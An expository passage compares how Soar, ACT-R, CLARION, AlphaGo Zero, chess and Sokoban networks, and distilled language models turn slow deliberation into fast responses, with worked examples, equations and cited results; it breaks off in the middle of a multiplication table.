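Soar builds a rule by tracing a subgoal's result back to the rule firing that produced it and the facts that rule matched. Facts that were in working memory before the subgoal began become conditions of the new rule. Soar traces facts that arose during the subgoal back in the same way, until only facts from before the subgoal remain. An earlier version of Soar used every fact that any rule matched during the subgoal, including those on dead ends, and the rules it learned were too specific.

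When Soar scores a move in the eight puzzle, the new rule it forms from the 6 gives the move a score of 1 if it puts a tile in that tile's goal cell. The rule works for any tile in any cell. It doesn't include the number 6 because no step in the subgoal depended on the tile's number.

On one puzzle, Soar examined 20 positions without learning. With chunking switched on, it examined 15, because rules from the first few moves helped with later ones. On the next attempt at the same puzzle it examined 10, as many as the solution required. When Soar had trained only on a different puzzle, with another start and goal, it examined 16, so the rules carried over only in part.

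The savings can be much larger in tasks with more to search. Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1 to work out how the parts of its computers should fit together, and Laird and colleagues rebuilt part of it in Soar. One small order took 1,731 decisions when Soar had no rules for choosing between options. Two such rules brought this down to 243, and eight more brought it to 150. People wrote all ten rules by hand, so the figures show how much deliberation a few suitable rules can replace but don't measure chunking.

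### Rules or remembered answers?

ACT-R, an architecture the psychologist John Anderson developed mainly to model human behaviour, shortens its work in smaller steps. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes ACT-R's method, production compilation, which merges two rules that fire one after the other. Suppose that when a model is given "3 + 4", one rule starts a search of memory for the sum and the next outputs the result. The merged rule outputs "7" without using memory. In models of people, selecting and applying one rule takes about 50 milliseconds, so the merger saves that time plus the retrieval time.

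ACT-R doesn't use a merged rule straight away. Each rule has a utility, a number that influences how often ACT-R selects it, and a new rule starts with a low one. The utility rises each time ACT-R creates the same rule again, until eventually ACT-R selects the new rule over the two it merged. Soar can use a rule after learning it once. This is convenient for a program but a poor match for people, who needed hundreds of trials in the 1977 letter searches. Laird reports that to model human learning closely, his group had to change Soar so that it learned each rule several times before using it.

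Any account of practice also has to explain why improvement slows down. Newell and Rosenbloom had argued in 1981 that the time people need for a task falls as a power of the number of trials. In its simplest form,

T = b × N^(−c)

where T is the time on trial N, b is the time on the first trial, and c sets how steep the improvement is. If b is 10 seconds and c is 0.5, the task takes 5 seconds on trial 4, 2.5 seconds on trial 16 and 1.25 seconds on trial 64. Each halving takes four times as much practice as the one before.

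Chunking can produce a curve of this shape. A learner soon has rules for small patterns because they recur often. Large patterns recur rarely, so the rules that would save the most time are learned late and seldom apply. According to Laird and colleagues, an early version of chunking showed the power-law improvement.

Gordon Logan's instance theory, which he published in 1988, gets the same curve without any new rules. In his view, people store a separate memory each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, all these memories race against each other and against the original calculation, and the person gives whichever answer arrives first. Practice makes people faster because the fastest of many memories tends to be very fast. Logan assumed that retrieval times follow a Weibull distribution, in which the chance that one memory takes longer than time t is

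exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the typical time and k the shape of the distribution. The chance that all of N independent memories take longer than t is this quantity multiplied by itself N times:

exp(−N × (t/s)^k)

This is the same distribution with s replaced by s × N^(−1/k), so the average winning time falls as a power of the number of memories. When k is 2, the average winning time with four memories is half that with one, as in the example above.

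Both theories produce the power law, so evidence for the law doesn't favor either one. The law may not even describe how individuals learn. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort found that an exponential curve usually fitted individual people's learning better. On an exponential curve, each trial removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save. When people learn at different rates, the average of their exponential curves can look like a power curve.

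Unfamiliar problems are a better test. Logan used alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether statements such as "A + 2 = C" are true. Beginners count through the alphabet, so adding 5 takes longer than adding 2. After a lot of practice with the same letters, the size of the number hardly matters. When Logan and Stuart Klapp switched practised people to new letters, the size mattered again. Instance theory predicts this, because people have no memories of the new problems to draw on.

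But a Soar-like learner could behave the same way here. Each step in counting on from A depends on the current letter, so tracing the answer back would make A and 2 conditions of the new rule, leaving it as narrow as a memory. The theories differ more clearly when a detail, such as the number on the tile, doesn't affect the steps. Chunking then predicts that practice with the 6 will help with the 3, while instance theory predicts that it won't, unless the calculation itself has become faster. ACT-R would predict some of each, because a merged rule is narrow if it has absorbed a particular fact, but not if it joins two general steps. ACT-R also has something like Logan's effect built in. The review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how retrieval time in ACT-R's memory for facts depends on a fact's activation, which rises with recent and frequent use.

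### CLARION: a skill first, then the rules

People can often do something before they can explain it, and Ron Sun designed CLARION to learn in that order. Its lower level is a neural network that learns from rewards, much like the model-free chooser in the theory of rat habits. Given a description of the situation, the network outputs a value for each possible action. After each action, training moves the value of that action towards the reward plus the value of the best action available next. The skill is spread over many weights, so a person would learn very little from reading them.

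The upper level holds explicit rules. In the version that Sun, Edward Merrill and Todd Peterson published in 2001, CLARION extracts a rule when an action turns out well and no existing rule covers the case. An action turns out well if the reward and the value of the new situation together exceed, by some margin, the value the network had given the action. At first, the rule applies only to that exact situation and prescribes the same action.

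CLARION then tries to generalise it. It keeps count of how often an action succeeds in the situations that a rule covers, and estimates the rule's reliability as

(successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

The added numbers keep small samples from producing extreme estimates, so a rule that has worked in its only trial gets 2/3 instead of 1. Suppose a rule for steering left when the sonar shows open water has worked 8 times out of 10. Its estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. If a wider rule that also covers a faint echo would have worked 13 times out of 14, its estimate is 14/16, or 0.875, and CLARION adopts the wider rule. The program compares the logarithms of these estimates, which rank the rules in the same order. It widens a rule only if that rule also does clearly better than taking the same action everywhere.

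If a rule starts to perform badly, CLARION narrows it by removing a value from its conditions, provided that this improves the estimate. It deletes rules that no longer cover any situation. The network also keeps learning, and CLARION combines the recommendations of both levels when it acts.

Sun, Merrill and Peterson compared CLARION with people in a simulated minefield. Each person had limited time to steer a vessel to a target using only instruments, including sonar, and the mines were in a new arrangement for each attempt. People who had to do another task at the same time learned less, while those asked to explain what they were doing learned more. CLARION reproduced both effects when the researchers made rules harder to form in the first case and easier in the second. In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, Sun (2024) cites this work as evidence that the two levels do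 better together than either does alone. That is a reasonable reading, but the researchers chose which settings represented distraction and explanation, so the match shows that two levels can explain the results but doesn't show that people have them.

CLARION extracts a rule by summarising what the network did and how it turned out, without examining the network's internal workings. Two networks with quite different weights could yield the same rule if they behaved alike. The program can then state a policy that fits its behaviour, but that policy doesn't describe how the network arrived at its choice.

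### What conversion loses

Soar also loses the reasons for a choice when it turns deliberate steps into a rule. While Soar compares moves, its working memory contains the candidates, the trial positions and the scores. Once the tie is over, Soar deletes the subgoal and keeps only the result. Its memory for past events stores snapshots of the main situation and leaves out the subgoals. Soar does record which facts led to which so that it can build the new rule, but Laird describes a "wall" between these records and anything the agent's own rules can read. Programmers can still see how a rule came about, though, by using the "explain" command listed in Soar's manual.

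When CogRec, which uses Soar, reaches an impasse, it queries a language model for advice, and chunking turns the advice into a permanent rule. From then on, the program follows the rule without querying the model. Some of the reasons for the advice never enter Soar, and the rule records none of them.

A learned rule in Soar is less rigid than a rat's habit. The rule for the 6 refers to wherever the current goal has the tile, so Soar can still use it when somebody changes the goal, as the puzzle with a different start and goal showed. However, the rules would not adapt to a change in the scoring method. The method used in the eight puzzle is an imperfect guide to progress, and Laird and colleagues note that chunking stores its imperfections too. If a programmer replaced it with a better method, the old rules would keep supplying the old scores, and Soar would never reach the impasse in which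 it would have used the new one. In this respect, Soar would resemble the overtrained rat that keeps pressing for a pellet it no longer wants.

A rule can also be too general if the result depended on something that the trace doesn't capture. For example, Soar might treat two moves as equally good because it can't find any difference between them. A rule that stored "these moves are equally good" would leave out that reason, and would still apply after Soar had learned which move was better. In 1986, Laird and colleagues listed recovery from overgeneralisation as a major thing Soar could not yet do. According to the current manual, a newer form of chunking reduces earlier problems with generality and correctness, and chunking is off by default.

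Even a correct rule can take a lot of computation to match. A person with a strong habit doesn't seem to search through all their other habits first, but Soar has to match its rules against working memory in every cycle. One badly formed rule can match in many ways. Laird and colleagues describe a rule that copies the unchanged parts of a situation. With seven unmoved tiles and seven interchangeable conditions, there are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 ways to pair them. Soar avoids this by splitting off a small rule that copies one item at a time.

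Solving a problem can take more computation after learning than before, a general difficulty known as the utility problem. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* presents a variant of Soar in which using a learned rule provably never takes more computation than the problem solving it replaces. This guarantee covers each rule when it is used, but it doesn't ensure that a program with a hundred thousand rules will be fast. The decision counts in the table above don't reveal the utility problem, because one decision can involve any amount of matching.

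### Is Soar's deliberation just more automatic steps?

Soar deliberates with the same parts it uses for automatic choices. In a subgoal, the same rules fire automatically, and the same procedure chooses among the results. Laird says of both Soar and ACT-R that complex thinking comes from sequences of basic cycles, with no extra module for planning or for thinking about thinking. Some of the choices have to be automatic. The three moves could tie again over which to score first, which would lead to an endless series of ties, so Laird and colleagues gave Soar a default rule that treats those options as equal.

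So Soar's deliberate and automatic behaviour differ in how they are organised. This supports the suggestion that deliberate thinking in people is a series of automatic steps held together by working memory, though it only shows that such an arrangement can work. All of Soar's rules read working memory, including those that settle a choice immediately, so using working memory can't be what separates the two types, as one half of Evans and Stanovich's definition holds. The other half, hypothetical thought, fits Soar better. When Soar slides the 6 on a copy of the board, it keeps the supposed position in the subgoal and leaves the actual position unchanged. This is what Stanovich called decoupling, and it no longer happens once a learned rule makes the trial unnecessary.

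An organisational difference can still be large. Soar's deliberation takes serial steps, adjusts at once to a new goal, and works on contents that other rules can read, so it meets the flexibility criterion and much of the cost and access criteria. It doesn't show the interference found in people, because its working memory has no size limit. ACT-R is closer to people in this respect because it has a small, fixed set of buffers. As for agency, Soar represents a goal and acts to reach it, but inspecting its rules doesn't show whether that amounts to having reasons.

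In CLARION, Sun divides mental processes by how they represent things, and explicitly not by speed. Explicit processes use symbols, and implicit processes, among which he includes language models, use patterns spread over many units. This is a difference in kind, but it doesn't quite match the difference between deliberate and automatic. A rule that CLARION has extracted from its steering is explicit, and a person can read it, yet it may recommend a turn in a single step without any weighing of alternatives. Such a rule meets part of the access criterion with almost no computation, a combination that the usual two-column lists of System 1 and System 2 leave out.

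## AlphaGo Zero: search that trains a fast network

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, also works out answers slowly and stores them in a form it can use at once. Chunking in Soar mainly saves the program from repeating the same deliberation, whereas AlphaGo Zero uses what it has stored to improve its next round of deliberation, and then learns from that round.

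Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. No player can examine more than a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version of the program, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its training began with human games, while AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random play.

### How the loop works

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network with two outputs. Given a position and its recent history, the network gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights are random at first, so neither output is useful yet.

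Before each move, the program runs a tree search made up of many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not evaluated yet. The network evaluates this position, the search adds it to the tree, and its value counts towards the average of every move that led there. So for each move the search keeps the network's original probability P, the number of visits N and the average value Q. At every step, it follows the move with the highest score:

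score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

The total covers all moves available in that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Early on, the second term dominates, so the search tries the moves the network initially rated highest. A move's second term shrinks each time the search visits that move, and eventually the results in Q determine which move the search picks.

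AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then chose a move by how many times the simulations had visited it, not by its average value. A move can get a high average from one lucky visit, but it collects many visits only if it keeps looking good. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picked moves at random in proportion to their visits, to vary the games. After that, it picked the most visited move.

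The program saved each position together with each move's share of the visits, π, and the eventual winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network's weights to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p + k × (sum of squared weights)

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second, summed over all moves, penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's visit shares. The last keeps the weights small so that the network doesn't merely fit its training games. The program learned from games against itself, becoming what DeepMind (2017) called "its own teacher". A new network had to win more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best one so far before it could take over. The winner then played another 25,000 games against itself, and the loop started again.

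### One position with three moves

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6, move B 0.3 and move C 0.1. Suppose also that positions reached through A are worth 0.2, those through B 0.6 and those through C 0. (In a real search, these values would vary from visit to visit.) Let c be 1. All three scores are zero before the first simulation, so let the search start with A, the most probable move.

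| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Search follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | B |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.30 | B |

On the fourth simulation, A's score has fallen far enough for the search to try B. B scores better than A, so the search keeps choosing it. After ten simulations, A has three visits, B has seven and C has none. The search has visited B more than twice as often as A, even though the network initially gave A twice the probability of B.

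The visit shares 0.3, 0.7 and 0 become the network's new target. With the old probabilities, the second term of the loss is

−(0.3 × log 0.6 + 0.7 × log 0.3) ≈ 1.00

If the network matched the target exactly, this term would fall to about 0.61. A single training step moves the network only slightly toward the target, and training mixes this position with thousands of others, so it has to find changes that help in many positions at once. This differs greatly from chunking, which stores a complete rule after one impasse.

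The search in the example never tried C, because the network had given it a low probability. If C were a brilliant move, the program might never find it. Silver and colleagues therefore added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search could try any move.

### Strength with and without search

AlphaGo Zero played better than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. A larger network trained for 40 days and then played in a tournament with five seconds per move. Silver and colleagues also entered a version without search, which always played the move the network gave the highest probability.

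"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" reports the results as Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The full program scored 5,185 and the network alone scored 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though nobody could check this by playing. Yet the network alone came close to AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the version that had used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

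The method also works for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presents AlphaZero, which applied the method to chess and outperformed the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training. Leela Chess Zero is a similar open-source program. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues measured both programs with and without a search of 400 simulations in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024).

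| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 |

The Go and chess ratings are on different scales, but search adds several hundred points or more in each case.

The full program meets the cost criterion fairly well, because its play depends on thousands of evaluations that take time. It is only partly flexible. If someone changed the rules of Go, the search would follow the new rules immediately but would still judge positions by what the network had learned under the old ones. Access is also limited, because the search uses the contents of the tree freely but passes on little besides the visit shares. The design doesn't settle whether the program has reasons of its own.

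### The psychological reading

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed essentially the same algorithm and took the idea from dual-process theory. In their account, a strong board-game player uses intuition to choose which lines to analyse, and repeated analysis improves the intuition. They liken System 1 to a neural network that chooses moves without looking ahead. Many earlier game-learning programs had only such a network. Anthony and colleagues added tree search as the counterpart of System 2. They called the method expert iteration, in which the search is the expert and the network is its apprentice.

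They tested it on a nine-by-nine board of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. First they trained a network to imitate a plain search of 10,000 simulations per move. With enough examples, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so it had learned most of what the search could do. Then they used the network to guide the search, and the guided search won 97 percent of its games against the plain one. The guided search ran at half the speed, but doubling the plain search's simulations let it win only 56 percent of games against the original version, so the network's intuition helped far more than extra deliberation in this kind of program.

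They also compared two training targets, the single move the search chose and the share of visits it gave each move. Both networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show how close a decision was, so training penalizes the network only a little for confusing two nearly equal moves. A network trained this way keeps slightly more of the deliberation than a Soar rule does, but it still isn't given the lines of play that made one move better.

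The parallel with people is looser than the paper's title suggests. Anthony and colleagues describe System 2 as conscious, rule-based and unique to humans, but tree search need not be any of these. The search also uses the network at every new position, so the slow process, like Soar's deliberation, consists largely of fast judgments plus some bookkeeping. A person can keep only a few lines of play in mind, while the tree grows with every simulation. *Learning to Play* (2026) also makes the comparison with Kahneman's two systems, but acknowledges that nobody knows how similar the machine's processes are to human thought.

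### Training assistants by the same alternation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a similar loop for tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. A person works with several copies of an AI assistant, breaking a hard question into easier ones, giving these to the copies and combining their answers. This amplification step does the job of the tree search. The distillation step then trains a new assistant to give the group's answer in one go. Copies of the new assistant help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks, which are very different from the open-ended questions it is meant for.

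The main objection is that errors may compound. Each assistant learns from a group made up of copies of the previous one, so a small fault could pass from round to round and grow. Suppose each round has a 1 percent chance of spoiling some ability that the assistant had. After 50 rounds, the chance that the ability is intact is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

Christiano's reply is that the group doing the training is more capable than the assistant it trains and can catch its mistakes, and that several copies can answer the same question and be compared. If three copies vote and their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is

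3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

At that rate, the ability would have about a 98.5 percent chance of surviving 50 rounds. Voting works against random slips, but it hardly helps when copies of one assistant make the same mistake, which they will tend to do because they have the same weights.

Go has a safeguard here that iterated amplification lacks. However inaccurate the network's evaluation of a position is, the game still has a winner, and the training loss includes that result. Anthony and colleagues did fine without requiring each new player to beat the old one, but their games still had winners. Iterated amplification uses no such external reward because it is meant for questions whose answers nobody can simply check.

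Researchers still use this general approach. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answers. The strong model, given the criticism, then teaches a copy of itself that can't see it. The aim is for the model to keep the benefit without the critic. Later language-model work distils written reasoning in a similar way.

### Chess without search

A network trained on the results of search might have learned only to recognise an enormous number of patterns, as an experienced player recognises a typical attack, or it might have learned to do some looking ahead itself. We can't determine which from its playing strength alone.

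Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play very strong chess without search. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position, at 50 milliseconds per move. This gave them about 15 billion values, which would take Stockfish about 24 years to compute on one machine. They then trained a network with 270 million weights and 16 layers to predict the value of a move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest value, without exploring any continuations.

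The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in blitz games against people on Lichess. It also found the entire correct sequence in 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the starting positions had appeared in training, so it can't have simply memorized the answers.

Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings for people and programs may not be comparable, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When several moves all led to near-certain victory, it could also switch between winning plans without finishing any, because it had no memory of its earlier moves. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the program still relied on some search.

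A network from the Leela project does better for its size. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024), shows it finding a long king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short once played. This could reflect long-term planning, or the network may have learned that a king is sometimes safe and useful on such squares. Researchers have to examine the network's internal computations to tell which explanation is right.

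### Look-ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the part of Leela that proposes moves, without the tree search. This network has 15 layers and gives its answer in a single forward pass. Each layer has a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could study what information the network stores at each square and layer.

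In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looked ahead, it should store information at h4 that is important to its choice of the knight move, whereas h4 should not matter much to that choice if the network only recognised patterns.

The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, for example with a piece added or moved. They chose alterations that changed Leela's answer but hardly affected a weaker network's. Then they copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the correct move's probability dropped, that square had been carrying information the network needed.

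Interfering at layer 10 with the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50 to 13 percent. The most that interfering with any other square did, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, was equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent.

Next they looked at attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. One head in layer 12 often passed information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. When the researchers set that connection to zero, changing one number out of about 1.5 million, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 percent. They also trained a small program, called a probe, to identify the third move from the network's activations. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared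 with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one, at least in some positions. The puzzles were a favourable selection, though. From 900,000, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They also followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies a lot with the position.

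Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Its playing strength rose from about 1,100 Elo after twelve layers to 2,268 after all fifteen. But in thousands of puzzles, including some checkmates in two, the network ranked the right move first at a middle layer and a different move first at the end.

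Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as before. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of them, and in 68 percent the network ended up playing a quiet move instead. They traced this to the late layers, which increasingly favour safe play. When they altered the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

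Leela's network can find a winning sacrifice and then reject it because of a general preference for safety. This is roughly the reverse of the textbook account of the bat-and-ball problem. Anyone who saw only the quiet move would conclude that the network had never found the sacrifice.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so a box in the wrong corner may make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers had not given it a search procedure or an explicit model of the game, so reinforcement learning researchers call it model-free, like the habitual chooser in the theory of rat habits.

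The agent is a three-layer network that runs three times before each action and keeps its internal state between runs. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They tested the agent for each of these.

The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Before the agent had moved, these readings often formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs of the network. The agent seemed to extend the paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, a method called bidirectional search.

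To check whether the plans mattered, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the agent's internal state to represent the long route. When they changed the representation of the agent's own path, it solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer. When they changed the representation of a box's path, it did so in 56 to 81 percent. Random changes of the same size worked at most about a third of the time.

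The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It comes mainly from examples where the agent's internal path hits a dead end and then changes to a longer route that works. Evaluation would look like this, but so might a process that just keeps extending paths and dropping broken ones. During training, though, the readable plans appeared at about the time the agent began to benefit from standing still, which would be an odd coincidence if the plans had no effect.

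### Why speed doesn't settle the classification

Leela's network looks clearly automatic from the outside, since it takes the same number of steps in every position, answers at once and shows no sign of search. Inside, it represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. This is at least close to what Stanovich calls decoupling, because the network represents the future rook move while still representing where the rook stands now. So we can't call a process automatic just because it is fast or because nobody wrote a search procedure for it.

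Finding look-ahead in the network doesn't make it deliberate either. Its layers run in sequence, but it can't spend longer on a hard position, so it meets the cost criterion only weakly. Later layers can use the future moves that earlier ones have computed, which gives the network a little access to them, but it can't report them. The Sokoban agent meets both criteria better, because it plans better with more time and carries its plan from one step to the next. Neither experiment provides evidence about agency.

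A network can meet half of the flexibility criterion by adapting to changed facts, yet be unable to adapt to changed goals. The Sokoban agent can cope with changed facts, and Bush and colleagues show it replanning in levels where walls appear and disappear. But Leela's network receives only the board and a few details such as castling rights, so nobody can tell it that checkmate now loses the game. It would keep looking ahead to checkmates, as an overtrained rat keeps pressing its lever. By the psychologists' test, the network's behavior would count as habitual. That would be correct about its fixed goal, but the test would not detect that the network computes the consequences of its moves.

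## Training language models to drop their written steps

Language models usually answer hard questions better if they write out intermediate steps first. But each written token requires another forward pass, so a long chain of thought is slow and takes a lot of computation. Several groups have therefore trained models to skip it. AlphaGo Zero's designers similarly trained its network to give immediately much of what the search had worked out. As with the chess networks, a fast and correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have stored the answer, or it may still be going through steps that nobody can see.

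### Why written steps help

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token, and every layer updates these lists using the hidden states of earlier tokens. In one pass through the network, the model can do only as many steps in sequence as it has layers. But once it has written a token, it can take that token in at the first layer of the next pass and build on it.

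A twelve-sided die can lie on a table in 60 orientations, since any of the 12 faces can be at the bottom and each allows five rotations. Suppose a model is given a list of turns and has to name the die's final orientation. The order of the turns matters, because tipping the die forward and then right leaves it in a different orientation than tipping it right and then forward. If the model writes down the orientation after every turn, each pass only has to apply one turn. If it writes nothing, it has to combine all the turns within its layers. It can use fewer layers by combining the first turn with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and then combining the results. If each layer halved the number of turns, ten layers could handle 2^10 = 1,024 turns, but a longer list would need more layers.

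*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what a transformer can compute when it reads n tokens and may write a given number of steps.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC0 |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with memory that grows as log n |
| About n | Enough to follow any finite-state machine |
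| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates can do simple logic and check whether most of their inputs are on, so the circuits can count easily. They can also multiply two numbers. A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states, as the die is always in one of 60 orientations. Tracking the state of some of these machines is probably beyond TC0, but nobody has proved this.

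The results also assume that the precision of a transformer's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. To show that written steps are enough, Merrill and Sabharwal also simplify attention, the mechanism that fetches information from earlier tokens, and slightly change two other components. The upper limits hold without these changes. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from different assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites one such result for transformers with fixed precision, and according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers that write nothing inside TC0. All these results describe what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may never find that setting.

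*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers, trained from scratch, on the mathematical form of the die problem. Networks that wrote the orientation after each turn got every answer right, even with 128 turns. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, which is chance. Other networks learned to do without written steps, although the researchers trained them with the correct orientation after every turn as a target. With two layers they could track about 8 turns, with four layers about 30, and with eight layers about 110. So a network can track many more turns than it has layers, but adding turns to the list didn't raise the limit.

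Some failures had more to do with training than with depth. The four-layer networks could track 30 turns in one pass. Yet networks trained to write down only some of the orientations did no better than chance, though each pass had to cover only several turns. Larger models fall even further short of what their depth allows. Qwen3-32B, an open model with dozens of layers, got 62 percent right on lists of four turns when it could write first, but never above 3 percent without writing. Four turns should be easy for a network that deep, so it apparently hasn't learned to track them without writing, which leaves trainers a lot of unused depth to work with.

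### Training on the answers alone

The simplest way to drop the steps is to let a model reason at length, throw the reasoning away and train the model on the answers. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, did this with Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. They call answering directly System 1 and generating any text before answering System 2. They ran a System 2 procedure several times on each question and, for most tasks, kept the answer only if the runs agreed well enough. They used no answer key. Then they trained the same model further to give those answers directly.

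The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the judging task, it gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with human judges.

| Task | Slow procedure | Direct | Slow | Direct after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase the question first | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | Rephrase the question first | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
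| Quiz questions that contain a biased hint | Rewrite the question without the hint | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Judging which of two answers is better | Score several criteria, then average | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| Grade-school mathematics | Write out the steps | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

On three of the tasks, the trained model beat the procedure it had learned from. The filter explains part of this, because without it the score for joining letters was 87.5 percent. Practice with the task also contributed, since the model's score rose from 30 to 69.5 percent when the researchers trained it on its own filtered direct answers, without the slow procedure. The reduction in tokens was largest for judging, where the slow procedure generated about 2,100 tokens per verdict and the trained model generated four.

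Mathematics didn't improve at all. Yu and colleagues attribute this to it needing a very different kind of reasoning, and compare it with tasks that people can't do without deliberating. They leave open when distillation will work. The other tasks need few steps in a row, which could explain the difference. A model can find the last letter of each word separately. To track a coin, it only has to know whether the number of flips is odd, and the judge can score all its criteria side by side. In a word problem, however, each result usually feeds into the next calculation.

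But the training data may also be to blame. It contained only 7,461 mathematics questions, and about 43 percent of the answers were wrong. Even a correct answer, such as 18, gives very little information about which numbers to multiply and which to subtract.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, kept the written steps at the start of training and gradually removed them. To multiply 12 × 34, for example, a model first learns to write the two partial products, 48 and 360, and then the answer, 408. It writes all numbers backwards, so that the ones digit comes first. Next, the trainers delete the first digit of the steps from the training examples and train the model to write the rest. They repeat this, one digit at a time, until the model goes straight from the question to the answer.

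By then, the network has to work out everything in the right-hand column below without writing it.

| Digit it writes | What it has to work out |
|---|---|
| 8 (ones) | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 0 (tens) | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1 |
| 4 (hundreds) | 1 × 3 + the carried 1 = 4 |

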